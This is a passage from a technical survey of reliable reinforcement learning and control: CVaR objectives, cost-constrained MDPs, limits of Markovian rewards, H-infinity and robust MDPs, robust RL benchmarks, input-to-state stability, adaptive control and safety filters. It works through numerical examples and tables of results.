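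Once the state includes the running total, the designer can solve the problem in two stages. For a fixed $z$, minimising the average shortfall below $z$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem on the larger state. The designer then searches for the $z$ that gives the highest CVaR, which is 9 in this example. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that the classic 2011 version of this method gives the learner no signal until the end of a run. They spread the signal over the steps without changing the optimum. Because the total is continuous, their algorithms round it to a grid. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation.

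Another approach added the current risk level to the state instead of the running total. It was popular for years and had published proofs, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that it can return a suboptimal policy for CVaR, although a similar method works for VaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) then proved that in some problems no single policy of this type is optimal at every starting risk level. Safety-critical policies trained this way may therefore be suboptimal for CVaR, even though their developers expected the algorithm to optimise it.

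One can also apply CVaR again at every step, which restores the recursion, but the result is hard to interpret and often too cautious. Petrik describes a measure, entropic risk, that fits the recursion even when applied to the whole return. But it is also hard to interpret, and its degree of caution depends on the scale of the rewards, so switching from dollars to cents can change the best policy.

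### Limits on cost

Much of safe reinforcement learning keeps the reward and adds a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit. The aim is to maximise the expected return $J_R$ while keeping the expected total cost $J_C$ at or below a budget $d$. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty whose size $\lambda$ changes during training:

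$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises this expression, called the Lagrangian. It raises $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers $\lambda$, but never below zero, when the policy is under budget.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a fast policy with a return of 10 and a cost of 40, and a careful one with a return of 6 and a cost of 10. The budget is 25. When $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm chooses the fast policy, which is 15 over budget. If the algorithm changes $\lambda$ by 0.01 for each unit over or under budget, $\lambda$ rises to 0.15. The fast policy now scores $10 - 0.15 \times 15 = 7.75$ and the careful one $6 + 0.15 \times 15 = 8.25$, so the algorithm switches to the careful policy. That policy is 15 under budget, so $\lambda$ returns to 0 and the cycle repeats.

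The best solution is to pick one of the two policies at random before each run, with equal probability, for a return of 8 and a cost of exactly 25. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that constrained problems sometimes need a randomised policy like this. No fixed penalty $\lambda$ makes this mixture the unique best choice. The fast policy scores highest below $\lambda = 0.133$, the careful one scores highest above it, and all mixtures tie at exactly that value. A team that stops training at an arbitrary moment gets either a policy that breaks the limit or one that earns a quarter less than the achievable return. With neural networks, according to *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the method doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets even the average limit.

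Keeping the average cost within budget may not be enough. The same paper gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. The average is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has four times the permitted cost. Costs can also be concentrated in particular situations. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) raises the concern that a policy might never break the rules in easy scenarios but often break them in a hard one. If the overall limit is 5% and the hard scenario makes up a tenth of missions, the policy could break the rules in half of the hard missions and still meet the limit. The paper therefore tests a separate limit for each scenario.

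A designer can also limit the average cost of the worst runs. In the example, the worst tenth of runs have an average cost of 100, so a limit of 25 on that average would rule the policy out. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) adapts the Lagrangian method to limits on this kind of average (CVaR) and on the probability of a high cost. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining cost budget to the state, with the aim of keeping every run within the limit. Some designers also add a filter that blocks unsafe actions while the policy runs.

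### What a reward function cannot express

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns a utility to a whole run, but reinforcement learning gives rewards step by step. To derive these rewards from the utility, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. It says that putting the same first step before two possible futures may only shrink the strength of a person's preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step. Someone who would gamble only after a good start violates this axiom.

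In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which tasks cannot be expressed by a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, and a reward expresses the task if ranking the policies by expected return gives the same order.

Their first theorem shows that, for tasks with several objectives such as speed and safety, a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes putting safety strictly first, ranking policies by their worst objective, and maximising one objective subject to a limit on another. For example, suppose one policy scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, and another scores 0 and 10. Judged by their worst objective, both get 0, while an even random choice between them averages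 5 on each objective and so gets 5. But under any single reward, the expected return of the random choice lies between the returns of the two policies, so it can't beat both.

The second theorem concerns risk. It shows that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all possible runs in the same order, then their returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ satisfy

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$$

for constants $a$ and $b > 0$. A designer who wants a cautious policy would like to replace the return with something like its square root or logarithm, which makes losses weigh more than equal gains. No reward on the original states and actions can do this in general.

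The third theorem covers what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what a policy could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some reward ranks policies correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task is trivial. These tasks matter for reliability because a policy that avoids states from which an accident is possible should be more robust to errors in its simulator than one that avoids only the accidents the simulator predicts.

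Skalse and Abate concede that their results depend on how they define a task. If a task is a single policy that always takes the same action in a given state, some reward makes that policy optimal, for example one that gives 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action. But a designer who could write down that reward would already have the policy. They define a task as a ranking of policies because training rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

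### Does a larger state answer the theorems?

Including the running total in the state largely avoids the problem raised by the second theorem. Each step's reward can then be the increase in the square root of that total. A run with original rewards of 4 and then 5 now receives $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and then $\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{4} = 1$, which add up to the square root of the original total. Maximising the expected sum of the new rewards therefore maximises the expected square root of the original total, at least without discounting. The theorem still holds, because it concerns rewards defined on the original states. Bowling and colleagues mention the same remedy for their own example of risk aversion.

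Success probability works the same way. CVaR needs the additional search over $z$, which lets a designer find its optimal policy, but no single reward reproduces its ranking of all policies. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that tracking the running total and the whole distribution of returns lets a designer optimise some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming can't handle even on the larger state. One of their trained agents could aim for any of a range of final scores in the video game Pong.

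Enlarging the state doesn't help with the limit on average cost, because the limit applies to an average over many runs and the state can only record the present one. Whatever the warehouse robot remembers about its run, a coin flip between the fast and careful policies has an expected reward halfway between theirs. Enlarging the state doesn't help with ranking policies by the worst of several averages either. Algorithms for these problems exist, as Skalse and Abate point out, but they adjust the reward during training or don't use a single reward at all.

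For modal tasks, the state could include a flag that shows whether the robot can still return to the start. Computing this flag in a new building requires knowing which doors lock behind the robot. The reward is simple once that is known, so the main difficulty becomes modelling the environment rather than specifying the reward.

The reward hypothesis is therefore too strong for some kinds of reliability, but the broader claim that designers can optimise for reliability holds up well. The designer still has to choose the deadline, the level $\alpha$ or the budget, and get the probabilities right. Petrik distinguishes chance events in a known environment from ignorance about the environment itself. CVaR calculated on one fixed model covers only the chance events.

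Doyle's fragile controller shows the difference. On its nominal model, the worst 1% of runs differ from the rest only in having unlucky noise, so no choice of $\alpha$ will reveal that a slightly stronger actuator makes the system unstable. Domain randomisation over the actuator gain would reveal it, even with the plain long-run average cost as the objective. In this case, a better description of what can go wrong improves reliability more than a more cautious objective does. That description is hard to get when data are scarce. An estimate of CVaR at 1% from a thousand test runs uses only the ten worst, and a kind of failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs will probably not appear in the thousand.

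## What does planning for the worst case gain, and what does it cost?

Like the infra-Bayesian agent, a worst-case planner doesn't need probabilities for the possible models. It collects the models in an uncertainty set and picks the policy whose lowest expected return across the set is highest.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 6, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.7, give or take 0.15, and otherwise nothing. Under the nominal model, the risky action's expected reward is 7, so the optimal policy takes it. In the worst case, the probability is 0.55 and the expected reward is only 5.5, so a worst-case planner takes the safe action. On average, the safe action yields 1 less than the risky one if the nominal model is right and 0.5 more in the worst case. It yields 2.5 less if the true probability is 0.85, but that possibility doesn't affect the worst-case planner's choice.

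The decision depends on the margin of error. With a margin below 0.1, the risky action is always worth more than 6, so the worst-case planner takes it too. A planner who minimises the largest possible regret would take it even at 0.15, because the risky action's regret is at most 0.5, against 2.5 for the safe action. But Petrik (2019) notes in the tutorial *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard in general decision processes, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

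### H-infinity control

George Zames and others introduced H-infinity control in the late 1970s and early 1980s, soon after Doyle's counterexample. LQG treats disturbances as random noise with a known distribution. H-infinity control allows any disturbance and limits how much damage it can do for its size. *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments* (2020) states the objective as

$$\min_{\text{policy}} \; \sup_{w} \; \frac{\text{cost}(w,u)}{\|w\|^2}$$

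where $w$ is the whole sequence of disturbances, $\|w\|^2$ is its energy (the sum of its squares) and $u$ is the sequence of actions. There is usually no formula for the best policy. The designer instead checks whether some policy keeps the ratio below a chosen level, then adjusts that level by repeated halving until it is as low as possible.

For the system $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$ with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step, the LQR policy is $u = -0.618x$ and the H-infinity policy is $u = -x$.

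| Policy | Average cost, random noise of variance 1 | Cost per step, constant push of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| H-infinity | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A constant push is the worst disturbance for the LQR policy. The H-infinity policy has the same cost for every disturbance of a given energy. Its cost is 24% higher than the LQR policy's under random noise and 45% lower under the constant push.

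The same limit protects against some modelling errors. If the model leaves out a flexible wing, the wing still responds to the aircraft's motion and pushes back on it, acting as a disturbance that depends on the state. By the small-gain theorem, the system stays stable if a signal always shrinks as it travels around this loop. In the example, LQR amplifies a disturbance's energy by a factor of up to 3.62, or its amplitude by up to 1.90. Stability is therefore guaranteed if the unmodelled part returns less than 1/1.90, or 53%, of the amplitude it receives. For the H-infinity policy, this threshold is 71%.

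One can also treat the problem as a game in which the controller minimises a cost function and an imaginary adversary picks disturbances to maximise it. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses this approach to train a policy for a quadrotor drone by reinforcement learning. The designer still needs a reasonably good model to start from.

### Robust Markov decision processes

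In a Markov decision process, the uncertain part is usually the transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that optimal policies can be very sensitive to these probabilities and that people often estimate them poorly. A robust decision process replaces each probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of distributions that it might be. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, had already connected such problems with H-infinity control. The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

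$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

For each action, the designer finds the distribution that makes the action look worst, then picks the action whose worst case is best.

This equation requires an assumption called rectangularity, which means the adversary may choose a distribution for each state and action independently. Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming* that the main results of dynamic programming hold under this assumption. They hold because the worst distribution in one state doesn't restrict what can happen in another, so a computer can solve many small problems one at a time. Without some assumption like this, the problem is NP-hard.

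Rectangularity can make the worst case worse than anything that could happen. Suppose a boat travels up a channel and back. Each leg takes 10 minutes in still water, and a current of unknown direction adds 3 minutes to one leg and takes 3 off the other. The round trip always takes 20 minutes. A rectangular set lets the current run against the boat on both legs, so the worst-case plan allows 26 minutes.

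How much computation robustness adds depends on the set of transition probabilities considered and on the software. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave an algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion and concluded that robustness adds practically no computation. In Petrik's inventory problem with 200 states and actions, however, an ordinary update took 0.04 seconds, while a robust update took over a minute with a general-purpose solver and 0.6 seconds with a specialised one. When the limit on errors applied to each state as a whole, the general-purpose solver took about 17 minutes and the specialised one 0.7 seconds.

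### The price of robustness

Operations researchers call the performance that a robust plan gives up in ordinary conditions the price of robustness. Petrik shows how it grows with the uncertainty set in a simulated farm problem. The state is the number of insect pests, from 0 to 50, and the policy chooses between no spraying and four pesticides of increasing strength. The size $\psi$ of the set limits the total change in the transition probabilities from each state and action, so $\psi = 0.05$ lets the adversary move 2.5 percentage points of probability from good outcomes to bad ones. The table gives the worst-case return, in dollars, of three policies:

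| Policy designed for | Model exact | $\psi = 0.05$ | $\psi = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\psi = 0$ (optimal) | 8,850 | −6,725 | −60,171 |
| $\psi = 0.05$ | 7,408 | −25 | −46,256 |
| $\psi = 0.4$ | −622 | −2,485 | −31,613 |

The second policy gives up 16% of the ordinary return and avoids almost all of the loss at $\psi = 0.05$. The third loses money even when the model is exact, and does worse than the second at $\psi = 0.05$. A designer who picks a very large set for safety could therefore get a policy that no farmer would want.

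The adversary's powers matter as much as the size of the set. Suppose all the actions in a state share one error limit of 0.05, and the adversary must commit before seeing which action the policy takes. The best policy then randomises among pesticides and earns \$7,306 if the model is exact and \$3,942 in the worst case.

A planner can also lower the price by assuming that not everything goes wrong at once. Take a route with 100 legs, each lasting 10 minutes on average, with independent deviations of up to 5 minutes that are equally likely to go either way. The full worst case is 1,500 minutes. If the planner allows for the maximum delay on only 30 legs, the schedule is 1,150 minutes, and the chance of exceeding it is at most

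$$e^{-30^2/(2 \times 100)} \approx 1.1\%$$

This limit of 30 is called a budget of uncertainty. The planner can raise it for more protection or lower it for more speed. Here, 30% of the extra time that full protection would take is enough to protect about 99% of trips. That estimate assumes delays are independent, so it would not hold in a snowstorm that slowed every leg. Petrik mentions a similar method for decision processes, which limits how many times the model may deviate from the nominal one.

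Robustness can require much less sacrifice when only the noise is uncertain. In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) studied LQG with an adversary who may choose any noise distributions within a radius $\rho$ of the nominal ones. They proved that the best policy is still linear in the measurements and that the adversary's best strategy is to make the noise larger without adding bias. A designer can therefore guard against a wrong noise model by assuming more noise and solving the ordinary LQG problem.

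In a one-step example, the state $x$ has variance 1 and the sensor's noise has nominal variance 1. The policy is $u = -ky$, where $y$ is the sensor reading, and the cost is $(x+u)^2$. The optimal $k$ at the nominal noise variance is 0.5, and a policy that guards against noisier sensors uses a smaller $k$.

| Largest noise variance in the set | Robust $k$ | Extra cost if the nominal model is right | Saving in the worst case |
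|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.84 |

There is no upper limit on how much planning for the worst case can save, and it adds at most 0.5 to the cost, since a policy that does nothing has a cost of 1 and the optimum has a cost of 0.5.

Taşkesen and colleagues got even more favourable results in simulations of ten random problems at each radius from 0 to 10. The robust policy's worst-case cost was far below that of the nominally optimal policy, and the gap widened as the radius grew. When the nominal distribution was correct, the robust policy's cost was only slightly higher. But these systems were easy to control. They had two state variables and ran for only two time steps, and most of the state would vanish after one step without any control. The researchers also assumed that the dynamics were known exactly. Assuming more noise,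 as they did, does not protect against a wrong actuator gain, and in Doyle's example it shrinks the margins.

### Choosing the set from data

A team with records of how the system behaved can use them to choose the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) builds a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over that region. The policy's return in use should then be at least that high with the same probability, provided the system hasn't changed since the team collected the data.

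The shape of the set also affects how conservative the policy is. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that using a separate interval for each probability can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Intervals let many probabilities take unfavourable values together, even when the data make that combination very unlikely. Their own sets rule out such combinations by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

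Petrik compares two ways of estimating a worst-case value from a small sample. An action leads to one of three states, worth 10, 5 and −1, with true probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In 11 trials, the states came up 4, 6 and 1 times. A standard confidence region at the 80% level gives a worst-case value of 2.1. A Bayesian method, which samples plausible distributions and takes the value that 80% of them exceed, gives 5.8. The confidence region gives a much lower value because it has to contain the true distribution, but the planner only needs a number that the true value is likely to exceed.

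The true value in the tutorial's example is 5.3, based on the stated probabilities. The tutorial gives 6.3, which is the value under the observed frequencies. The Bayesian bound is therefore too high, which can happen at a confidence level of 80%, while the very cautious bound of 2.1 holds. The Bayesian bound also depends on a prior. The confidence region needs hardly any assumptions, but making it a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as much data, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

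### When trusting the estimate works better

A team with plenty of data may not need a set at all. Certainty equivalence means fitting a model and then designing the policy as if the fit were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared it with an earlier robust design for LQR. Recht is the same researcher who criticises optimal control as a foundation for engineering. If the estimated matrices are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the extra costs satisfy

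$$\text{robust design:} \;\; \le C_1\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{certainty equivalence:} \;\; \le C_2\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the system. Four times as much data typically halves $\varepsilon$, which halves the first bound and cuts the second to a quarter.

The square appears because the cost is nearly flat around its minimum. In the system $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, suppose the designer estimates the coefficient of $x_t$ as 1.1 instead of 1. The resulting policy's cost is 1.3% above the optimum. With an estimate of 1.2, the error doubles and the excess cost quadruples to 5.2%. The H-infinity policy for this system has a cost 24% above the optimum under random noise, however accurate the model is.

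These are upper bounds, so by themselves they don't prove that the robust design does worse. But Mania and colleagues report that in earlier experiments on the robust design, certainty equivalence also did better once the error was small enough. They stress that guaranteeing certainty equivalence will stabilise the system requires a much smaller error than the robust design does.

It is hard to tell from the theorem how small. The theorem multiplies $\varepsilon^2$ by the fifteenth power of a number that reflects the size of the system's matrices and its optimal gain. Even in the one-variable example, that factor is about 1.9 million, so the guarantee would require a far more accurate estimate than the policy needs. The researchers say a longer formula could give a tighter bound. The bound also grows for systems that are hard to steer, and the nearly uncontrollable system of Bernat and colleagues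 shows that the danger is real for such systems. So certainty equivalence is a good choice for a well-behaved machine with plenty of data, and a robust design is safer when data are scarce or the machine is close to uncontrollable.

### Robust reinforcement learning

A designer can't solve the robust Bellman equation state by state for a neural network. RARL instead trains the policy against a second network that applies disturbances, while EPOpt trains it on the sampled models in which it does worst. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that such methods can miss the worst model when it lies between the sampled ones, and can be unstable or overcautious in training.

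Their method, RAPO, avoids searching through models. If the adversary may choose any distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $\epsilon$ of the nominal distribution $\hat p$, the worst expected value is

$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \max_{\eta > 0} \Big( -\tfrac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big] - \tfrac{\epsilon}{\eta} \Big)$$

The right-hand side uses only outcomes from the nominal model and one unknown, $\eta$, which sets how much extra weight bad outcomes receive. In the example from the start of this section, a budget of $\epsilon = 0.05$ gives $\eta \approx 0.065$. Each outcome of 10 then gets about half the weight of each outcome of 0, which changes the probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.45 and gives a value of 5.5, as before.

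RAPO uses a small network to predict $\eta$ at each step. It also trains on simulators with different physical parameters, giving more weight to those where the current policy does badly.

Kim and Sreenath tested planning for the worst case on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 metres. A test outside the training conditions doubled both limits and the range of the random forces. The tracking errors cover only the runs that didn't crash.

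| Method | Crashes, shifted | Error, usual conditions (cm) | Error, shifted (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| RARL | 25% | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| RAPO | 0% | 7.6 | 9.4 |

EPOpt and RARL were less accurate than plain domain randomisation in usual conditions and crashed more often after the shift, so worst-case training doesn't always beat random variation. RAPO lost almost no performance in usual conditions, but it needs more computation per step. The crash rates are rough because they supposedly come from 20 runs, which can't produce 12% or 16%. Even zero crashes in 20 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

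The results were similar for a simulated walking robot. Within the training range of 80% to 120% of the robot's normal mass, inertia, friction and motor strength, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside that range, PPO's return collapsed, while RAPO's declined modestly.

### What robust training can damage

Some robust training guards against small changes in what the policy observes, such as altered pixels in a video game, instead of changes in the dynamics. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this training damages what a policy has learned about the actions it doesn't take.

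These methods learn a value for each action, which is the expected return from taking it and then acting as well as possible. Robust training adds a penalty whenever a small change in the observation could make another action look better than the best one. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to raise the value of the best action and lower that of its closest rival. Suppose the true values of three actions in one state are 1, 0.5 and 0.45, and the third action is the best in another state. Training might raise the first and third values by 10% and lower the second by 10%, giving 1.1, 0.45 and 0.495. The best action still ranks first, but the other two have switched places.

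To check for this, Korkmaz made trained policies take the action they ranked second-best or worst in a random share of states. The table gives the average performance loss across all shares, from no states to every state, where 0 is no loss and 1 is the lowest possible score.

| Game | Robust, second-best | Robust, worst | Standard, second-best | Standard, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
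| RoadRunner | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Freeway | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

In all three games, the robust policy lost more when it took the action it ranked second-best than when it took the one it ranked worst. The standard policy ranked the two correctly, though only by a small margin in Freeway. The robust policies also overestimated their returns, but they scored about as well as the standard ones in normal play, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

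This could matter in a system with a safety filter that blocks the policy's first choice and falls back on its second. Korkmaz concludes that robust training removes the ability to reason and generalise, but results from three Atari games can't support so broad a claim. The finding also concerns only methods that add a penalty to learned action values, not H-infinity control or robust decision processes, where the uncertainty is in the disturbances or the dynamics.

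### What the set leaves out

A worst-case guarantee covers only the models in the uncertainty set. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the planner allows for error in the 0.7 probability but treats the safe action's reward of 6 as exact. If the safe action sometimes fails too, it may be the worse choice.

The set can also cover the right kind of error but get its size wrong. Petrik's policy for $\psi = 0.05$ roughly breaks even in the worst case it was designed for, but it can lose \$46,256 at $\psi = 0.4$. That is still better than the ordinary optimal policy, and RAPO's quadrotor similarly flew well with a load twice as heavy as any in training. But the worst-case calculation doesn't guarantee protection outside the set, and two policies with the same worst case inside the set can behave very differently just outside it.

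## What makes a policy degrade gradually instead of failing abruptly?

One guarantee holds for every policy, whatever its designer prepared for. Suppose rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and a shift changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $e$, a measure called total variation. At each step, the shift can at worst move a share $e$ of the probability from the most valuable next state to the least valuable one. The values of those two states differ by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the discounted losses over a whole run gives

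$$|V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}| \le \frac{2\gamma R e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, the limit is 198, which is almost uninformative because returns in this problem lie between −100 and 100 and so can't differ by more than 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor of 2 drops out and the limit is 99, but then the return can't exceed 100. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for a change in the policy instead of the world. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its penalty term has a factor of 19,800, and they consider the bound too loose to predict returns.

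But small shifts can do great damage. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and never fails, for a return of 100. After a shift, it has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down permanently, and its return falls to about 50. If a mechanic instead has a 50% chance at each step of repairing the broken machine, the return is about 98. The shift is equally large in both cases, but the return falls much less when the system can recover.

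The bound is even less useful for many physical changes. If a robot's motor becomes slightly stronger and there is no noise, every action leads to a slightly different state than it did before. The total variation distance is then at its maximum ($e = 1$), however close the two states are. A useful guarantee of gradual loss therefore has to depend on how the system and its policy behave together.

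### Input-to-state stability

Control engineers have a definition for systems that recover from disturbances. Let $x_k$ be the state at step $k$, measured from the target, and let $w_k$ be the disturbance, which can include the effect of modelling errors. The system is input-to-state stable if

$$\|x_k\| \;\le\; \beta(\|x_0\|, k) + g\Big(\sup_{j<k} \|w_j\|\Big)$$

as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, define it. The first term depends on where the system started and dies away over time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far. The function $g$ is continuous, rises with the disturbance and equals zero when there is none, so a small disturbance can only cause a small lasting deviation.

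For the system $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k$, the state's long-run distance from the target is at most 2 if disturbances are at most 1, and at most 4 if they are at most 2. Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 raises those limits to 100 and 200. The definition rules out a sudden jump in the limit as disturbances grow, but it allows a very steep rise.

A Lyapunov function $V$ can prove this kind of stability. The designer has to show that

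$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \;\le\; -a(\|x_k\|) + s(\|w_k\|)$$

where $a$ and $s$ are zero at zero and increase from there. In the picture of a marble in a bowl, disturbances kick the marble up the side, but the further it is from the bottom, the more it falls back at each step. It therefore stays below roughly the height at which the two effects balance.

Doyle's fragile controller passes this test. On its nominal model it is a stable linear system, and every such system is input-to-state stable. It still fails when the actuator is 1% too strong, because the definition puts a fixed limit on the disturbance, while the effect of an actuator error grows with the action. The one-variable system $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + w_k$ shows what happens. Suppose a modelling error adds $\delta x_k$ to each step, on top of outside disturbances of at most 1. The largest lasting deviation is then $1/(0.1 - \delta)$:

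| Modelling error $\delta$ | Largest lasting deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.09 | 100 |
| 0.10 | no limit |

The loss is gradual at first, then grows steeper and becomes unlimited at a threshold. A designer who knows only that the system is input-to-state stable still has to find that threshold, for instance with the small-gain theorem.

Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for policies trained by model-free reinforcement learning, but a suitable reward can produce this kind of stability. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) studied a reward that engineers already use to train humanoid robots. It is based on a function $V$ that a known controller can shrink by a fixed fraction at every step. The reward penalizes the policy in proportion to $V$ and adds a further penalty whenever $V$ falls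 by less than a chosen fraction $\lambda$.

Because the known controller is available as an option, the optimal policy's total remaining cost $J^\star$ can't exceed a fixed multiple of $V$. Each step's cost is therefore at least a fixed share of what remains, and it follows that

$$J^\star(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\lambda)\, J^\star(x_k)$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the remaining cost halves in about 14 steps. The optimal policy is then input-to-state stable under bounded disturbances, at least near the target. The same holds for a learned policy whose actions differ from the optimal ones by a bounded amount, because that difference acts like another disturbance.

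This is a good argument for the defenders of optimality, because the structure comes from optimising. Its weak point is the bound on the policy's errors. The bound has to hold in every state of the region, and a high average return doesn't show that it does. The proof also leaves out the limits of the neural network and the impacts of a walking robot's feet. In a simple test with one moving mass, a trained policy stayed within the predicted bound from all 2,000 sampled starting states. A humanoid trained with the same kind of reward went from standing still to a steady gait.

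### Adapting to the change

A policy can also keep its performance by adjusting while it runs. Vernade and colleagues tested this on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. They trained a policy for a million steps with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, then ran it without further training. After 200,000 more steps, they halved the damping of every joint, as lubrication might. The policy's performance dropped drastically because it still applied the turning forces that suited stiffer joints.

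The robot needed the same gait as before, but different forces to produce it. The researchers therefore had the policy choose joint angles instead of forces, and added a simple controller that turned each desired angle into a force. Part of that force is $k\dot\theta$, where $k$ is a gain and $\dot\theta$ is the joint's velocity. If the joint's own damping is $c$, the controlled joint behaves as if its damping were $c - k$. When $c$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, setting $k = -0.2$ brings the effective damping back to 0.4.

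With a fixed low-level controller, the robot did only slightly better after the change than with the original policy. For the adaptive version, the researchers fitted a linear model to 200,000 steps of normal running. At each step, the controller compared the joint's movement with the model's prediction and adjusted $k$ to reduce the difference. This restored the joints' normal behaviour, so the unchanged policy could run well again.

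The standard form of this method, model-reference adaptive control, has a proof that the tracking error shrinks even if the controller's gains never settle on their ideal values. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that covers both the tracking error and the error in the gains, and it requires that some setting of the gains would make the machine match the model. The Half-Cheetah's feet strike the ground in ways that no linear model can reproduce, so the researchers restarted the model from the robot's real state at every step. With that change, the proof no longer applies. They also had to make the adjustments extremely small to avoid instability.

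The researchers knew the damping would change and let the controller adapt only the gain that compensates for damping. A weaker motor would have required changes to the other gains too. They tested one size of change, so the experiment shows recovery but not how the loss grows with larger shifts. Adaptation also takes time, so it can't help a robot that falls in the first second after a shift.

### A filter with a fallback

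A safety filter stands between the policy and the machine, passing on the actions it predicts to be safe and replacing the others. Predicting far enough ahead is hard. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the filter has to act while the wall is still at least 40 metres away.

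Schoellig and colleagues describe several ways to find that boundary. A computer can work out the largest safe set of states in advance, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive filter searches at each step for a backup plan that leads to a small region known to be safe and allows the action if it finds one, which takes more computation while the machine is running. Either way, the filter checks every action, whereas the limit in a constrained decision process usually applies to an average over runs.

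The filter's boundary still comes from a model. If a wet road reduces the car's braking to 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a filter set for 40 metres will react too late. So a filter helps against an unexpected shift only if its boundary includes some margin.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it before the next measurement, since longer gaps between measurements save communication and computing. A filter predicts the machine's tilt at the end of each gap. If the predicted tilt is too large, the filter substitutes the action of an LQR controller and the shortest possible gap. To test the filter with the wrong mass in its model, the researchers changed the machine's real mass by 30% in either direction and left the filter's settings unchanged.

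| Real mass | Pendulum: filter active | Pendulum: mean gap | Cart-pole: filter active | Cart-pole: mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% lighter | 30.5% of steps | 0.246 s | 13.9% of steps | 0.201 s |
| As modelled | 0% | 0.396 s | 0% | 0.317 s |
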